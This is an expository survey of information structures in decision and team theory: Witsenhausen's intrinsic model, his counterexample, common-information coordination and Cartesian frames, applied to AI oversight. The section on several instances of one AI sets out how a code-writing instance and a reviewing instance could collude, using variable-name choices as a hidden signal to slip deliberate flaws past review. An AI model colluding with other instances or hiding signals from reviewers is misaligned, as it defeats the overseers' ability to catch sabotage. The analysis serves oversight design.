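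A strategy is a function from configurations to actions, and it must be measurable with respect to the agent's field. That is, for each action, the configurations that the strategy maps to it must form an event the agent can recognise. In a finite model, the strategy must assign the same action to every configuration in an atom. An approver who sees the assistant's choice has four strategies: always go, always stop, copy the assistant, and do the opposite. An approver who sees nothing has only the first two.

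An atom resembles an information set, except that it contains complete configurations rather than points in a tree at which the player is about to move. All the agents' fields are therefore collections of subsets of the same space, and a modeller can change what one agent knows without rebuilding anything else. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, a machine-learning paper from 2024, gives this as a reason for preferring the approach over game trees. It also uses a single move by nature, whose result the players learn gradually.

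Fields can also describe information that depends on what others do. Suppose a test report shows the approver whether there is a fault, but only if the assistant chooses "go". The approver's field then has three atoms: the assistant stops (four configurations), the assistant goes and there is a fault (two), and the assistant goes and there is no fault (two). The approver therefore has 2³ = 8 strategies, none of which can respond to a fault when the assistant stops.

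### Memory as inclusion

If one agent's field includes another's, the first agent can tell apart everything the second can. This turns statements about memory into statements about inclusion. Take a program that acts at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treat each decision as a separate agent. Let Iₜ be its field at time t, and let Aₜ be the field of events that concern only its action at time t. Heymann and colleagues express the main conditions as follows:

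| Condition | Requirement at each time t |
|---|---|
| Memory of past information | Iₜ includes Iₜ₋₁ |
| Memory of past actions | Iₜ includes A₀, …, Aₜ₋₁ |
| Perfect recall | Iₜ includes all of these |
| No knowledge of later actions | Every event in Iₜ depends only on nature and on actions before t |

An agent that sees the result of a coin flip in the morning and forgets it by evening violates the condition in the first row, because the event "heads" belongs to its morning field but not its evening field.

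Inclusions cannot express absent-mindedness. Each agent acts only once, so the absent-minded driver's two exits need two agents. These agents could follow different strategies, which the real driver cannot do, so the modeller has to require that they follow the same one. Teneketzis's version of the model can include this requirement because it lists the permitted combinations of strategies separately from the fields.

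### One outcome, several or none

In a tree, the players' strategies and the chance events pick out a single path. The intrinsic model has no path to follow. Instead, an outcome has to satisfy a set of simultaneous equations, one for each agent. If ω is the state of nature, u = (u₁, …, uₙ) is the list of actions and λᵢ is agent i's strategy, the closed-loop equations are

uᵢ = λᵢ(ω, u) for every agent i.

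Each agent's action must equal what its strategy prescribes, given everything that happens, which gives one equation per agent. A model is solvable if these equations have exactly one solution for every combination of strategies and every state of nature. Heymann and colleagues prefer the word "playable".

Now suppose that the assistant's choice may depend on the approver's, and the approver's on the assistant's. A modeller could easily draw this by accident, with one arrow to show that the approver reviews the assistant's decision and another to show that the assistant respects the approver's. Each of them has four strategies, which makes 16 combinations:

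| Strategies | Combinations | Outcomes for each combination |
|---|---|---|
| At least one ignores the other's choice | 12 | One |
| Both copy | 1 | Two: both go, or both stop |
| Both do the opposite | 1 | Two: only the assistant goes, or only the approver goes |
| One copies and the other does the opposite | 2 | None |

If each copies the other, the equations are x = y and y = x, and the model doesn't determine whether the change takes effect. If the assistant copies the approver and the approver does the opposite of the assistant, the assistant can choose "go" only if the approver does, but the approver chooses "go" only if the assistant chooses "stop". Supposing that the assistant chooses "stop" leads to the same contradiction.

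A diagram with both arrows therefore describes a system that no one could run. It also leaves expected utility undefined, because if a successful change is worth 1, the pair of copying strategies is worth either 1 or 0. An analyst who picks the better solution without saying so has assumed that the two parties coordinate perfectly. Teneketzis gives a similar example with two agents and notes that the problem of finding the best strategies is then not well posed.

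The usual remedy is to add the missing stages to the model. Perhaps the assistant makes a provisional choice, the approver responds to it, and the assistant then makes a final choice. That requires three agents, one for each decision, and every combination of strategies has one outcome. If the assistant provisionally chooses "go", the approver copies that choice, and the assistant then chooses the opposite, the result is "stop". The three-stage model also shows that the assistant can still change its choice after the review, which may be a safety problem.

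Mutual dependence is sometimes legitimate. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) note in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* that equations with cycles can describe the state an ongoing process settles into. They also consider it too strict to require a unique solution for every combination of strategies when the modeller already knows which strategies the components use. In a study of incentives, though, the analyst usually searches through all the strategies for the best one, and a single combination without a definite outcome can make the search fail.

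### Why an agent cannot condition on its own action

Solvability rules out self-information, where an agent's information depends on the action it is about to take. Heymann and colleagues prove this result, which Witsenhausen stated without proof.

Suppose an agent could tell apart two configurations, h and h′, that differ only in its own action. Its field would then contain an event E that includes h but not h′. Let every other agent ignore its information and take the action it takes in h, which is also its action in h′. Let this agent take its action from h when the configuration is in E, and its action from h′ otherwise. This strategy is measurable because E is in the agent's field. Both h and h′ then satisfy all the equations, so the model is not solvable.

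The strategy in the proof amounts to "do whatever I do", which any action satisfies. If the agent has two actions, it could also adopt the strategy "do whatever I don't do", and then no action would satisfy it.

Some later work, including *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), a study of electricity use, makes the absence of self-information part of the model's definition. This requirement rules out only the simplest kind of circularity. The assistant and the approver meet it, since neither conditions directly on its own choice, but together they still produce a model with no solution.

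### Causality and the clapping hands

Witsenhausen proved that a model is solvable if its fields satisfy a condition he called causality. A model is causal if the modeller can assign an order of the agents to each configuration so that no agent's information depends on later actions. More exactly, once the order up to and including a given agent is fixed, the events that agent can recognise may depend only on nature and the actions of earlier agents.

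The order may differ from one configuration to another. Suppose an alarm sounds in some states of nature, and both the assistant and the approver hear it. If it sounds, the approver chooses first and the assistant sees the choice; if it is silent, the assistant chooses first and the approver sees the choice. A graph of who may depend on whom would have arrows in both directions, as in the faulty model above. But this model is causal because each state of nature has a definite order, and the model's equations always have exactly one solution.

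But solvability does not guarantee causality, as Witsenhausen proved with a three-agent model. In Heymann and colleagues' illustration of the model, Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a circular table with their eyes closed. Each must extend either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. Each player hears a clap exactly when the other two players' hands touch, and the player's choice of hand may depend on whether he or she hears one.

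This model is solvable because each of the 4³ = 64 combinations of strategies has exactly one outcome. There are two cases, depending on what the players would do if they heard nothing. If all three would reach left, or all three right, no hands meet, nobody hears anything, and these choices are the only solution. Otherwise exactly two neighbours would reach towards each other. Their hands meet, and the third player hears the clap and responds to it. The response cannot cause another clap, because the other two are already reaching towards each other, so this case also has only one outcome.

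Yet nobody can play this game. Each player must know whether the other two players' hands have touched before choosing a hand, so no player can go first. Three computer programs would likewise hang if each waited for a message about how the other two had acted, even though an analyst who solved the equations would predict a definite result.

Teneketzis describes a condition called deadlock-freeness. It requires that, for every combination of strategies and every state of nature, the actions can be ordered so that none depends on itself or on a later action. Causality implies deadlock-freeness, which implies solvability. Solvability is therefore too weak a test for a model of a real system, and the modeller should also find an order in which the agents could act.

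### Kuhn's theorem without a tree

The intrinsic model has no preferences, so it is not a game. Heymann and colleagues turn it into one by grouping the agents into players and giving each player preferences over the outcomes. They call this a game in product form, because a product of sets replaces the game tree. Each agent represents one of its player's decisions, and a player may have different information at each decision.

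The model also describes random choice in terms of information. Suppose each agent has its own random number. In a behavioural strategy, each agent uses only its own number, while in a mixed strategy, each of a player's agents can use the numbers of all that player's agents. Forgetful Bob from the matching-pennies example would have two agents, who could use their shared numbers to make matching random choices.

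The definition of perfect recall has to allow for a variable order of moves. A player has perfect recall if its agents can be ordered, possibly differently in different configurations, so that each one can tell which of the player's agents came before it and knows what they knew and did. Heymann and colleagues prove that, in a solvable model, perfect recall implies that the player's own decisions satisfy a form of causality, so the player has a consistent past and future even if the modeller never specified a sequence.

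Heymann and colleagues' version of Kuhn's theorem says that if a player has perfect recall, then for each of its mixed strategies and any strategies of the other players, some behavioural strategy gives every event the same probability as the mixed strategy does. The theorem covers continuous choices, such as a price or a steering angle. An earlier theorem by Robert Aumann also allowed continuous choices, along with an infinite sequence of moves, but it required a fixed order. Heymann and colleagues allow the order to vary but let the player act only finitely many times.

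They also prove a converse. Suppose a player's decisions satisfy the causality condition and each offers at least two actions, but at one decision the player lacks information that was available at an earlier one, or does not know which action was taken there. Then, for some strategies of the other players, the player has a mixed strategy that no behavioural strategy can match.

### Dependence that holds only in some contexts

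Causal inference, the study of how to work out an action's effects from data, describes similar relations. A structural causal model defines each variable as a function of other variables, called its parents, and random noise. Researchers usually draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each parent to the variable. In 2021, Heymann and colleagues replaced the list of parents with an information field and called the result an information dependency model. Each variable takes the place of an agent, and its field specifies what its value may depend on.

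An information field can hold more detail than an arrow. In the example with the test report, an ordinary graph has an arrow from the fault to the approver's decision because the approver sometimes learns of the fault. The field also specifies that this dependence holds only when the assistant chooses "go". To find which variables matter in a given context, the modeller restricts the field to the configurations in that context and looks for the smallest set of variables that accounts for what remains. When the assistant stops, that set is empty.

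The same device can represent an intervention. The modeller adds a switch variable that determines which of two fields another variable has. One model could then cover both an approver who receives the test report and one who does not, which helps in measuring what the report contributes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave three rules for deciding when data from an undisturbed system reveal the effect of an intervention. Heymann and colleagues reduce them to a single condition. A set of variables W separates two other sets if one can divide W between them so that the two enlarged sets share no member and no ancestor, when ancestors are traced without passing through W. If W separates them, the two original sets are independent once the values of W are known.

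The condition also works for some models with cycles, including one derived from the clapping hands. Three variables, X₀, X₁ and X₂, depend on one another in the same way as the players. Two more variables feed into them from outside, X₃ into X₀ and X₄ into X₁. X₃ and X₄ are independent given the values of X₀, X₁ and X₂, but they can be dependent given only X₀ and X₁. For example, when X₀ = 0 and X₁ = 1, the probability that X₄ = 1 is 0.1 if X₃ = 0 and 0.474 if X₃ = 1. An existing rule for cyclic models apparently fails to detect the independence given all three variables. The condition applies only to variables with a finite or countable number of values, and the researchers suspect that they cannot remove this restriction.

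### What the model offers for AI systems

The model's main benefit for analysing an AI system is a set of checks to make before calculating incentives. The modeller has to say which events each decision maker can recognise, confirm that nobody's information includes their own pending action, and find an order in which everyone could act. The example of the assistant and approver shows how an ordinary-looking description of oversight can fail the last check. Such failures seem most likely where several AI agents and people work at the same time. De Lara (2024) recommends the model for such settings, where the decision makers have no common clock.

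The intrinsic model is difficult to use. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 configurations, even without chance events. An agent that sees the other nine choices has 512 atoms and 2⁵¹² strategies, a number with 155 digits. Nobody can check solvability by trying every combination of strategies, so in practice modellers look for a causal order and rely on Witsenhausen's theorem. Continuous actions require measure theory, because a field containing every set of actions would allow strategies for which expected utility is undefined.

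Finding good strategies is harder still. Dynamic programming, the standard method for problems with several stages, generally requires each decision maker to know everything that earlier ones knew. Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, constructs a version for any team that acts in a fixed order, but has to redefine the states and actions to do so. Even very small problems can be hard. Yüksel reports that one Witsenhausen published in 1968 had gone unsolved for 50 years.

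The model also leaves out limits on computation, since a measurable strategy may be too hard for any real agent to calculate.

The clearest applications to AI are in learning theory rather than safety. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that common models of learning by trial and error assume very regular patterns of information, which real problems may not have. It presents a general model with an explicit information structure, and proves an upper limit, which depends on that structure, on how much experience an algorithm needs. *Universal Decision Models* (2021) bases a more abstract theory of decision making on information fields. For a safety analyst, the intrinsic model is worth the extra effort when the order of moves is in doubt, since a tree or an influence diagram will usually give the same answer with less work when the order is known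 and fixed.

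## Teams whose members know different things

Witsenhausen's intrinsic model specifies what each decision maker can recognise, but not what any of them wants. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in the 1950s and 1960s, adds the assumption that they all want the same thing. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) lists the parts of a team problem as the members, the decisions open to each, the information each has, the common objective, and whether the members communicate.

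A team optimum is a combination of strategies with the best expected result the team can achieve. A person-by-person optimum is a combination that no member can improve by changing only their own strategy, which is the same as a Nash equilibrium among players who all receive the same payoff. Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, but the converse is false.

Suppose two inspectors, Ana and Ben, watch a machine that is faulty with probability 1/4. Each takes a separate reading that is correct 80% of the time, and the machine stops only if both press a button. The team earns 1 if a faulty machine stops or a sound one keeps running, and 0 otherwise. If each inspector presses the button exactly when their own reading shows a fault, a faulty machine stops with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a sound one keeps running with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The team's expected utility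 is then 1/4 × 0.64 + 3/4 × 0.96 = 0.88. Pooling the two readings would not improve it.

Suppose neither inspector ever presses their button. The team earns 0.75, and neither Ana nor Ben can raise that alone, because pressing only one button has no effect. An analyst who improved one strategy at a time could stop here and underestimate how much the team can earn. A single forgetful player can get stuck in the same way, since its separate decisions are like those of different team members.

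### When linear strategies are best

A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes. Radner found conditions under which any person-by-person optimum of a static team is also a team optimum. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) restates his theorem in a more general form. Besides some technical conditions, this version requires the cost to be a smooth, convex function of all the members' actions together, which means roughly that its graph is a single bowl. The inspectors' yes-or-no choices do not meet this requirement.

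If the cost is also quadratic and all the uncertain quantities are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best strategies are linear. Each member multiplies their observation by a fixed number and perhaps adds a constant. The analyst then only has to find a few numbers instead of searching through all possible functions.

For example, let X be an unknown quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. Ana and Ben each observe X plus an independent error, also with variance 1. Each contributes a number, and the loss is the squared difference between X and the sum of their contributions. Working alone, Ana should contribute half her reading, for an expected loss of 1/2. If she and Ben both contribute half their readings, the expected loss is still 1/2, because together they overreact to the readings.

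If Ben multiplies his reading by b, Ana's best multiplier is (1 − b)/2. If they start from b = 1/2 and take turns choosing the best response to each other's multiplier, they choose 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, approaching 1/3. When both use 1/3, the expected loss is 1/3. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of strategies, linear or nonlinear, does better.

### Knowing what earlier members knew

In a dynamic team, at least one member's action affects what another observes. Yüksel and Saldi distinguish three information structures for teams that act in a fixed order:

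| Information structure | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Each member knows everything that earlier members knew | Ana reads and adjusts a machine. Ben sees her reading, then takes his own. |
| Partially nested | If a member's observation depends on someone's earlier action, the member knows what that person knew | As above, but Chen has also adjusted a machine elsewhere. Ben does not see Chen's reading, and Chen's work does not affect Ben's machine. |
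| Nonclassical | Someone's observation depends on an earlier action, but they lack information on which that action was based | Ben takes a reading from the machine Ana adjusted, without seeing hers. |

In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved that partial nesting makes linear strategies optimal in a dynamic team with linear effects, quadratic costs and Gaussian uncertainty. Since Ben knows Ana's reading and the rule she follows, he can calculate her adjustment and subtract its effect from his own reading, leaving an observation she could not have influenced. Doing this for every member turns the dynamic team into a static one, to which Radner's theorem applies.

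This works because Ben already knows everything he could learn from Ana's adjustment. If he lacks her reading, he can learn something from it, so she may have a reason to signal, that is, to choose an action partly for what it reveals to a later decision maker.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that signalling can make linear strategies a poor choice even in a very simple team. The initial state x₀ is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then subtracts u₂ from the state. The team wants to minimise

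J = E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²].

The first controller knows the state exactly but is penalized for moving it, while the second can move the state without penalty but has only a noisy reading of it. Researchers usually study the case σ = 5 and k = 0.2, in which the penalty for moving the state by u₁ is 0.04 × u₁².

If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate a quantity with variance 25 from its noisy reading, and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If the first controller cancels the state completely, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. A linear strategy removes a fixed fraction of the state. Removing 80% would cut the second controller's expected squared error to 1/2, but the movement would cost 0.64, for a total of 1.14. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) derives the best linear strategies, which remove about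 4% or 96% of the state. Both cost 0.96, only 0.16% less than doing nothing.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then needs only to work out the sign, which the noise almost never hides because the two points are so far apart. The first controller is in effect using the state to signal to the second. The cost is about 0.4043, nearly all of it for moving the state. Linear strategies cannot separate the values in this way, because they turn one bell curve into another and leave no gaps between possible values.

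Yu-Chi Ho points out in *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (2008) that the best pair of linear strategies is a person-by-person optimum. If either controller keeps its linear strategy, the other's best reply is linear too. Both must change together to reach the better solution, because the second controller must know what the target points mean.

Zhu and Başar show that moving the two points closer, to +4 and −4, reduces movement and brings the cost below 0.3742. Using more points reduces movement further, but the second controller finds them harder to distinguish. The best strategies found by computer look like a staircase with slightly sloping steps. Tseng (2019) reports a cost of 0.166897 in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, which appears to be the lowest known.

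| Strategies for σ = 5, k = 0.2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear pair | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen's two points, ±5 | 0.404 |
| Best two points | 0.365 |
| Best strategies known | 0.167 |
| Second controller also knows x₀ | 0 |

The last row describes a different problem, with a classical information structure. A second controller that knew x₀ and the first controller's rule could calculate x₁ exactly and cancel it without penalty.

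A computer search cannot show that nothing better exists. Ho wrote in 2008 that researchers believed no one could improve on a solution from 2001, which had a loss of about 0.1673, but later searches found slightly better ones. The general problem is also hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that a version with discrete values is NP-complete.

Longer chains are even more complicated because a controller in the middle has to interpret one signal and produce another. Zhu and Başar study a three-controller version in which the first two use linear strategies and have the same penalty for movement. In the best solution they found, the first two share the work, and the total penalty is 0.901. In two other solutions, the first controller does nearly all the work or the first two leave it to the third. Both have a total penalty of about 0.958, and small adjustments would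 not improve either. Sharing is best only when the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either end of that range the best linear solution changes abruptly, so a small error in the model's variance can change which controller should act.

### Where nonlinear strategies become optimal

For decades, nobody knew exactly which values of σ and k make a nonlinear strategy optimal. In October 2026, Lu and Li, in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026), proved where the boundary lies. If σ is at most 1/2, linear strategies are always optimal. If σ is larger, let q be the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

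σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

The critical weight is then

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²).

The optimal pair is linear and essentially unique if k is at least k_c, but every optimal strategy for the first controller is nonlinear if k is smaller. For σ = 5, q is about 0.0194 and k_c is about 1.98. The coefficient on movement in the cost formula is k², so it would have to be about 98 times as large as in the usual example before linear strategies became optimal. As σ grows, k_c approaches 2 but never reaches it.

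The proof focuses on very large initial states, which are rare. Lu and Li take a strategy in which the ratio of x₁ to x₀ converges to a fixed number as the initial state grows. They compare it with a strategy that moves every state beyond a distant threshold to a single point, which the second controller then treats as a code. Below the boundary, this change lowers the cost if the threshold is far enough out, so the original strategy was not optimal. In an optimal strategy, the ratio must therefore keep fluctuating, however large the state becomes.

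This means that, below the boundary, no optimal strategy for the first controller is tame, and no ordinary neural network could represent one exactly. A function is tame if its graph is definable in an o-minimal structure, a mathematical setting in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, exponentials and staircases with finitely many steps are tame. The sine function is not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. A tame function must eventually stop alternating between rising and falling, so a tame strategy would make the ratio settle down.

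The theorem does not imply that simple strategies perform much worse. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 pairs of values below the boundary and found an improvement over the best linear strategy at only 39, possibly because the gains at the others were tiny or occurred only in rare states. They found no improvement at the 86 pairs above the boundary. Wu and Verdú had already shown in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that the optimal strategy always increases with the initial state and that a smooth function can recover the initial state from its output.

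### The common-information method

Witsenhausen's controllers share no observations, but many real teams share some information, such as a log everyone can read. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses this shared information to turn a team problem into a problem with one decision maker.

The analyst divides each member's information into a common part, which everyone has and remembers, and a private part, then imagines a coordinator that sees only the common part. For each member, the coordinator chooses a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of that member's private information. Each member then applies their prescription to what they privately know. The coordinator adds no information to the team, and the team doesn't need a real one, because each member can calculate the same prescriptions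 from the common information.

Suppose Ana and Ben can both see whether their machine is old or new, and that 60% of old machines are faulty but only 10% of new ones. For a new machine, the coordinator should tell both inspectors to follow their readings, which gives the right result with probability 0.928. For an old machine, it should tell Ana always to press her button and Ben to follow his reading. This gives the right result with probability 0.8, compared with 0.768 if both follow their readings. A single inspector with both readings would do slightly better, at 0.832, by stopping an old machine if either reading showed a fault. The coordinator cannot arrange that, because Ana and Ben each see only one reading and the machine stops only when both press.

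The method also shortens the search. Nayyar and colleagues give an example with two members who share one binary observation, have one private binary observation each, and choose between two actions. Each member has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, so the team has 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common observation separately. For each value, each member has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator evaluates only 32 pairs in total.

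If the team acts repeatedly, the coordinator keeps a probability distribution over the state and the members' private information, and updates it whenever new information becomes common. The result is a POMDP in which the coordinator's actions are prescriptions. It accounts for signalling, because when a member's action becomes public, the coordinator knows which rule produced it and can infer something about the private information behind it. The method covers, for example, teams that share everything after a fixed delay and teams that share at regular intervals.

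However, there can be very many prescriptions. A member with ten private binary observations and two possible actions has 2¹⁰²⁴. Yüksel also notes that the method depends on the members having common knowledge. In Witsenhausen's problem, the coordinator would see nothing and would have to choose both controllers' complete strategies at the start, which is the same as solving the original problem.

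### Several instances of one AI

A developer may run many instances of one AI model at the same time, with the same trained parameters but different conversations, files or tools. Instances that pursue the same objective form a team, even if the developer did not intend that objective. An analyst could model them as one agent that knows everything any instance knows, or as separate agents whose actions carry no information to one another. Witsenhausen's example shows how far off both models can be. Under the first, the cost is 0, which the real controllers cannot achieve. The second leads to the linear solution, whose cost of 0.96 is nearly six times that of the best strategies known.

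The two errors have different consequences when the instances may be working against an overseer. Suppose one instance writes code and another reviews it for security flaws. In the worst case, both want to let deliberate flaws through but report accidental ones, so that the reviews look honest. A flaw the reviewer finds is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and the code itself does not show which. But the writer can choose between two equally suitable names for a variable and use one of them only when it has planted a flaw. An automatic formatter swaps the names 10% of the time.

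| Model of the two instances | Flaws handled as the pair wants |
|---|---|
| One agent with pooled information | 100% |
| A team that signals with an agreed code | 90% |
| A team whose members choose their codes independently | 50% |
| Separate agents that do not signal | 50% |

An overseer who assumes the instances pool their information might abandon a review process that still catches some deliberate flaws. An overseer who assumes the instances don't signal to each other would expect the process to catch half of the deliberate flaws, when it might catch only a tenth. If the instances were cooperating with the overseer instead, the first assumption would make the overseer rely on them too much, and the second would make the overseer rely on them too little.

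The difference between 90% and 50% depends on whether the instances use the same code. Either name could stand for a deliberate flaw, so there are two codes, and they work equally well. If each instance picks one at random, they match half the time. The reviewer succeeds 90% of the time when the codes match and 10% when they do not, so it succeeds 50% of the time overall, no better than guessing. A team optimum assumes that the members have settled on the same combination of strategies. Instances with the same parameters might do so without communicating, because they reason alike, but whether they do is an empirical question about the particular model. A shared random seed, or an instruction that both instances can read, could also get them to use the same code.

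The common-information method offers a model between the two extremes, in which shared instructions and files would be common information and each instance's own conversation would be private. The overseer could then calculate the best result the instances could achieve for themselves, including by signalling, without assuming that each can see what the others see. The accuracy of this calculation depends on which actions and observations the model includes. If the model records whether the reviewer approved the code but omits variable names, the analysis will not include the channel in this example, even though the instances can still use it.

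Such a model can also show the effect of interfering with a channel. If the formatter chose between the two names at random, the variable name would carry no information and the pair would be back to 50%. In Witsenhausen's problem, a nonlinear code is never worthwhile when the initial state's standard deviation is at most half that of the noise. That exact threshold applies only to his problem, and an AI that writes long documents could hide a signal in many other choices.

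## Cartesian frames: inferring what an agent observes from its options

In game trees, information fields and team models, the modeller specifies what each decision maker knows and works out the possible strategies from that. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the reverse, in which the modeller lists everything the agent could do and infers from the list what the agent observes. For example, if an agent's options include every possible rule for carrying an umbrella based on the weather, it observes the weather.

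Garrabrant and Abram Demski argued in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is part of its world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* applies that criticism to models that assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, with inputs and outputs crossing it. A modeller could treat a speaker's output as the movements of their mouth or as the words they say, and this choice should not affect the conclusions. Garrabrant therefore starts from the facts an agent can make true, which include facts about both the movements and the words.

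### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option for the agent, each column is a possible environment, and each entry is the world that results. Formally, it is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options, E is the set of environments, and a · e is the entry in row a and column e.

An option can be a complete strategy covering many years. A column specifies everything the agent's choice leaves open, including how other people would respond to it. Game theorists draw similar tables for two-player games, but with payoffs as the entries. A frame has no payoffs and does not specify which option the agent will or should choose.

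Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. The agent can ensure an event if some row contains only worlds in the event, and can prevent it if some row contains none of them. The agent controls the event if it can do both. Garrabrant calls such events controllables, and they take the place of outputs.

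This agent controls both whether it has an umbrella and whether its umbrella matches the weather. It can always carry an umbrella, which ensures that it is never in the rain without one. But it does not control whether it is in the rain without an umbrella, because no option guarantees that outcome when the sun might shine.

### Reading observation off the table

An agent observes an event S if, for any two of its options, it also has the option "the first if S holds, otherwise the second". Garrabrant calls these combined options conditional policies. More exactly, for every a₀ and a₁ in A there must be an option a such that, in every environment e,

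- a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and
- a · e = a₁ · e if a · e is not in S.

The umbrella agent observes rain. It has two choices in rain and two in sun, and the table contains all 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. For instance, "always carry if it rains, otherwise never carry" is the third row, and the reverse is the fourth.

If the modeller deletes those two rows, the agent no longer observes rain, because nothing in the table combines "always carry" with "never carry". The weather, the agent's two basic actions and the four possible worlds are all the same as before. Deleting other rows gives less obvious results:

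| Options in the table | Does the agent observe rain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Yes | Every combination is available |
| Always, never, only in rain | No | "Never if it rains, otherwise always" is missing |
| Always, never | No | Both conditional policies are missing |
| Only in rain | Yes | There are no different options to combine |

By this definition, an agent observes an event if it is completely free to let its choice depend on that event, which is different from having a sensor or knowing a fact. Rohin Shah points out in his Alignment Newsletter that a single missing conditional policy is enough to make an event unobservable. For example, an agent with three options can carry an umbrella exactly when it rains and still not observe rain. An agent with only one option observes every event, because it has no other options to combine it with.

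The definition can be used to check a model that lists strategies without stating what the agent can observe. Suppose a table gives a human overseer four options: always stop an AI system, never stop it, stop it only if it is faulty, and stop it only if it is sound. The modeller has assumed, intentionally or not, that the overseer can observe whether the system is faulty. If the real overseer cannot, the last two options do not belong in the table.

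### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Suppose the umbrella agent could observe whether it was going to carry an umbrella. It would then have the option "never carry if I carry, otherwise always carry". Under this option, the agent would have to leave the umbrella at home if it was going to carry it, and carry it if it was not, so no row of the table could describe the option.

Garrabrant (2020) generalises the argument in *Cartesian Frames*. If an agent observes an event, each column must lie entirely inside the event or entirely outside it. Otherwise, some column would contain an option a₀ that leads outside the event and an option a₁ that leads inside it, and the conditional policy "a₀ if the event holds, otherwise a₁" would contradict itself in that column. But if the agent controls an event, one row lies entirely inside it and another entirely outside, so every column contains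 worlds both inside and outside the event. The agent therefore cannot both control and observe the same event.

In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), Garrabrant shows that the theorem fails only for a table with rows but no columns, where all the conditions hold trivially. A related result covers events that the agent can ensure, whether or not it can also prevent them. If the agent also observes such an event, the event is inevitable, meaning that every world in the table belongs to it.

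Witsenhausen's rule that an agent's information cannot depend on the action it is about to take has a similar basis. In his model, breaking the rule can leave the equations without a solution, whereas in a Cartesian frame the contradictory option cannot exist.

An event can also be neither controlled nor observed. The agent with only "always carry" and "never carry" cannot influence the rain or respond to it. An event is observable only if the environment determines it and the agent has all the conditional policies.

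The extreme cases show how much this notion of observation differs from the ordinary one. If the agent could choose the weather as well as the umbrella, its table would have four rows and one column. It would control every event that was neither certain nor impossible, but observe none of them. If the environment chose both, the table would have one row and four columns, and the agent would observe everything and control nothing.

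Garrabrant also adds a column to the umbrella table in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every option leads to the same world in that column, so the agent counts as observing the meteor even though it never exists to see it. The agent also loses all control, because every row now contains the meteor world, so no event can include all of one row and none of another. To discuss what the agent controls if there is no meteor, the modeller has to delete the column.

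The theorem suggests an order in time, with anything the agent observes settled before anything it controls, but a single frame does not represent time. In Shah's example, Alice plays white in a game of chess. Her options are complete strategies, which include her first move. Bob's first move is not observable in her frame because her first move cannot depend on his reply. If the modeller treats Alice's first move as part of the environment, Bob's first move becomes observable for the rest of her decisions. Repeating this after each move produces a series of frames in which Alice gradually loses control and gains observations.

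### Planning before looking

Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observability, some of which are easier to understand as operations on the table. One separates the rainy column from the sunny one and treats them as the tables of two agents, one promised rain and the other promised sun. Each agent has two distinct options, so choosing one for each gives four combinations. If the original table had all four rows, the combinations reproduce it. If it had only "always carry" and "never carry", the combinations add two rows, which shows that the original agent did not observe rain.

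Another definition gives the agent the choice of weather, then returns that choice to the environment. Starting from the table with two rows, the first step lets the agent bring about any of the four worlds. After the second step, the agent keeps a separate choice of umbrella for each kind of weather, so it again has four options instead of two. An event is observable if these two steps leave the original table unchanged, apart from duplicate rows and columns.

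A third definition represents the agent as a team of two. One member's choice about the umbrella takes effect only in rain, and the other's only in sun. Each member knows this but has no guarantee of what the weather will be.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* relates the split into two promised agents to "updateful" observation, and the team to "updateless" observation. An updateful agent looks at the weather, rules out the worlds that do not fit, and then decides, while an updateless agent chooses a plan for every kind of weather in advance and keeps to it. Since the definitions are equivalent, both agents have the same options whenever the event is one the agent observes.

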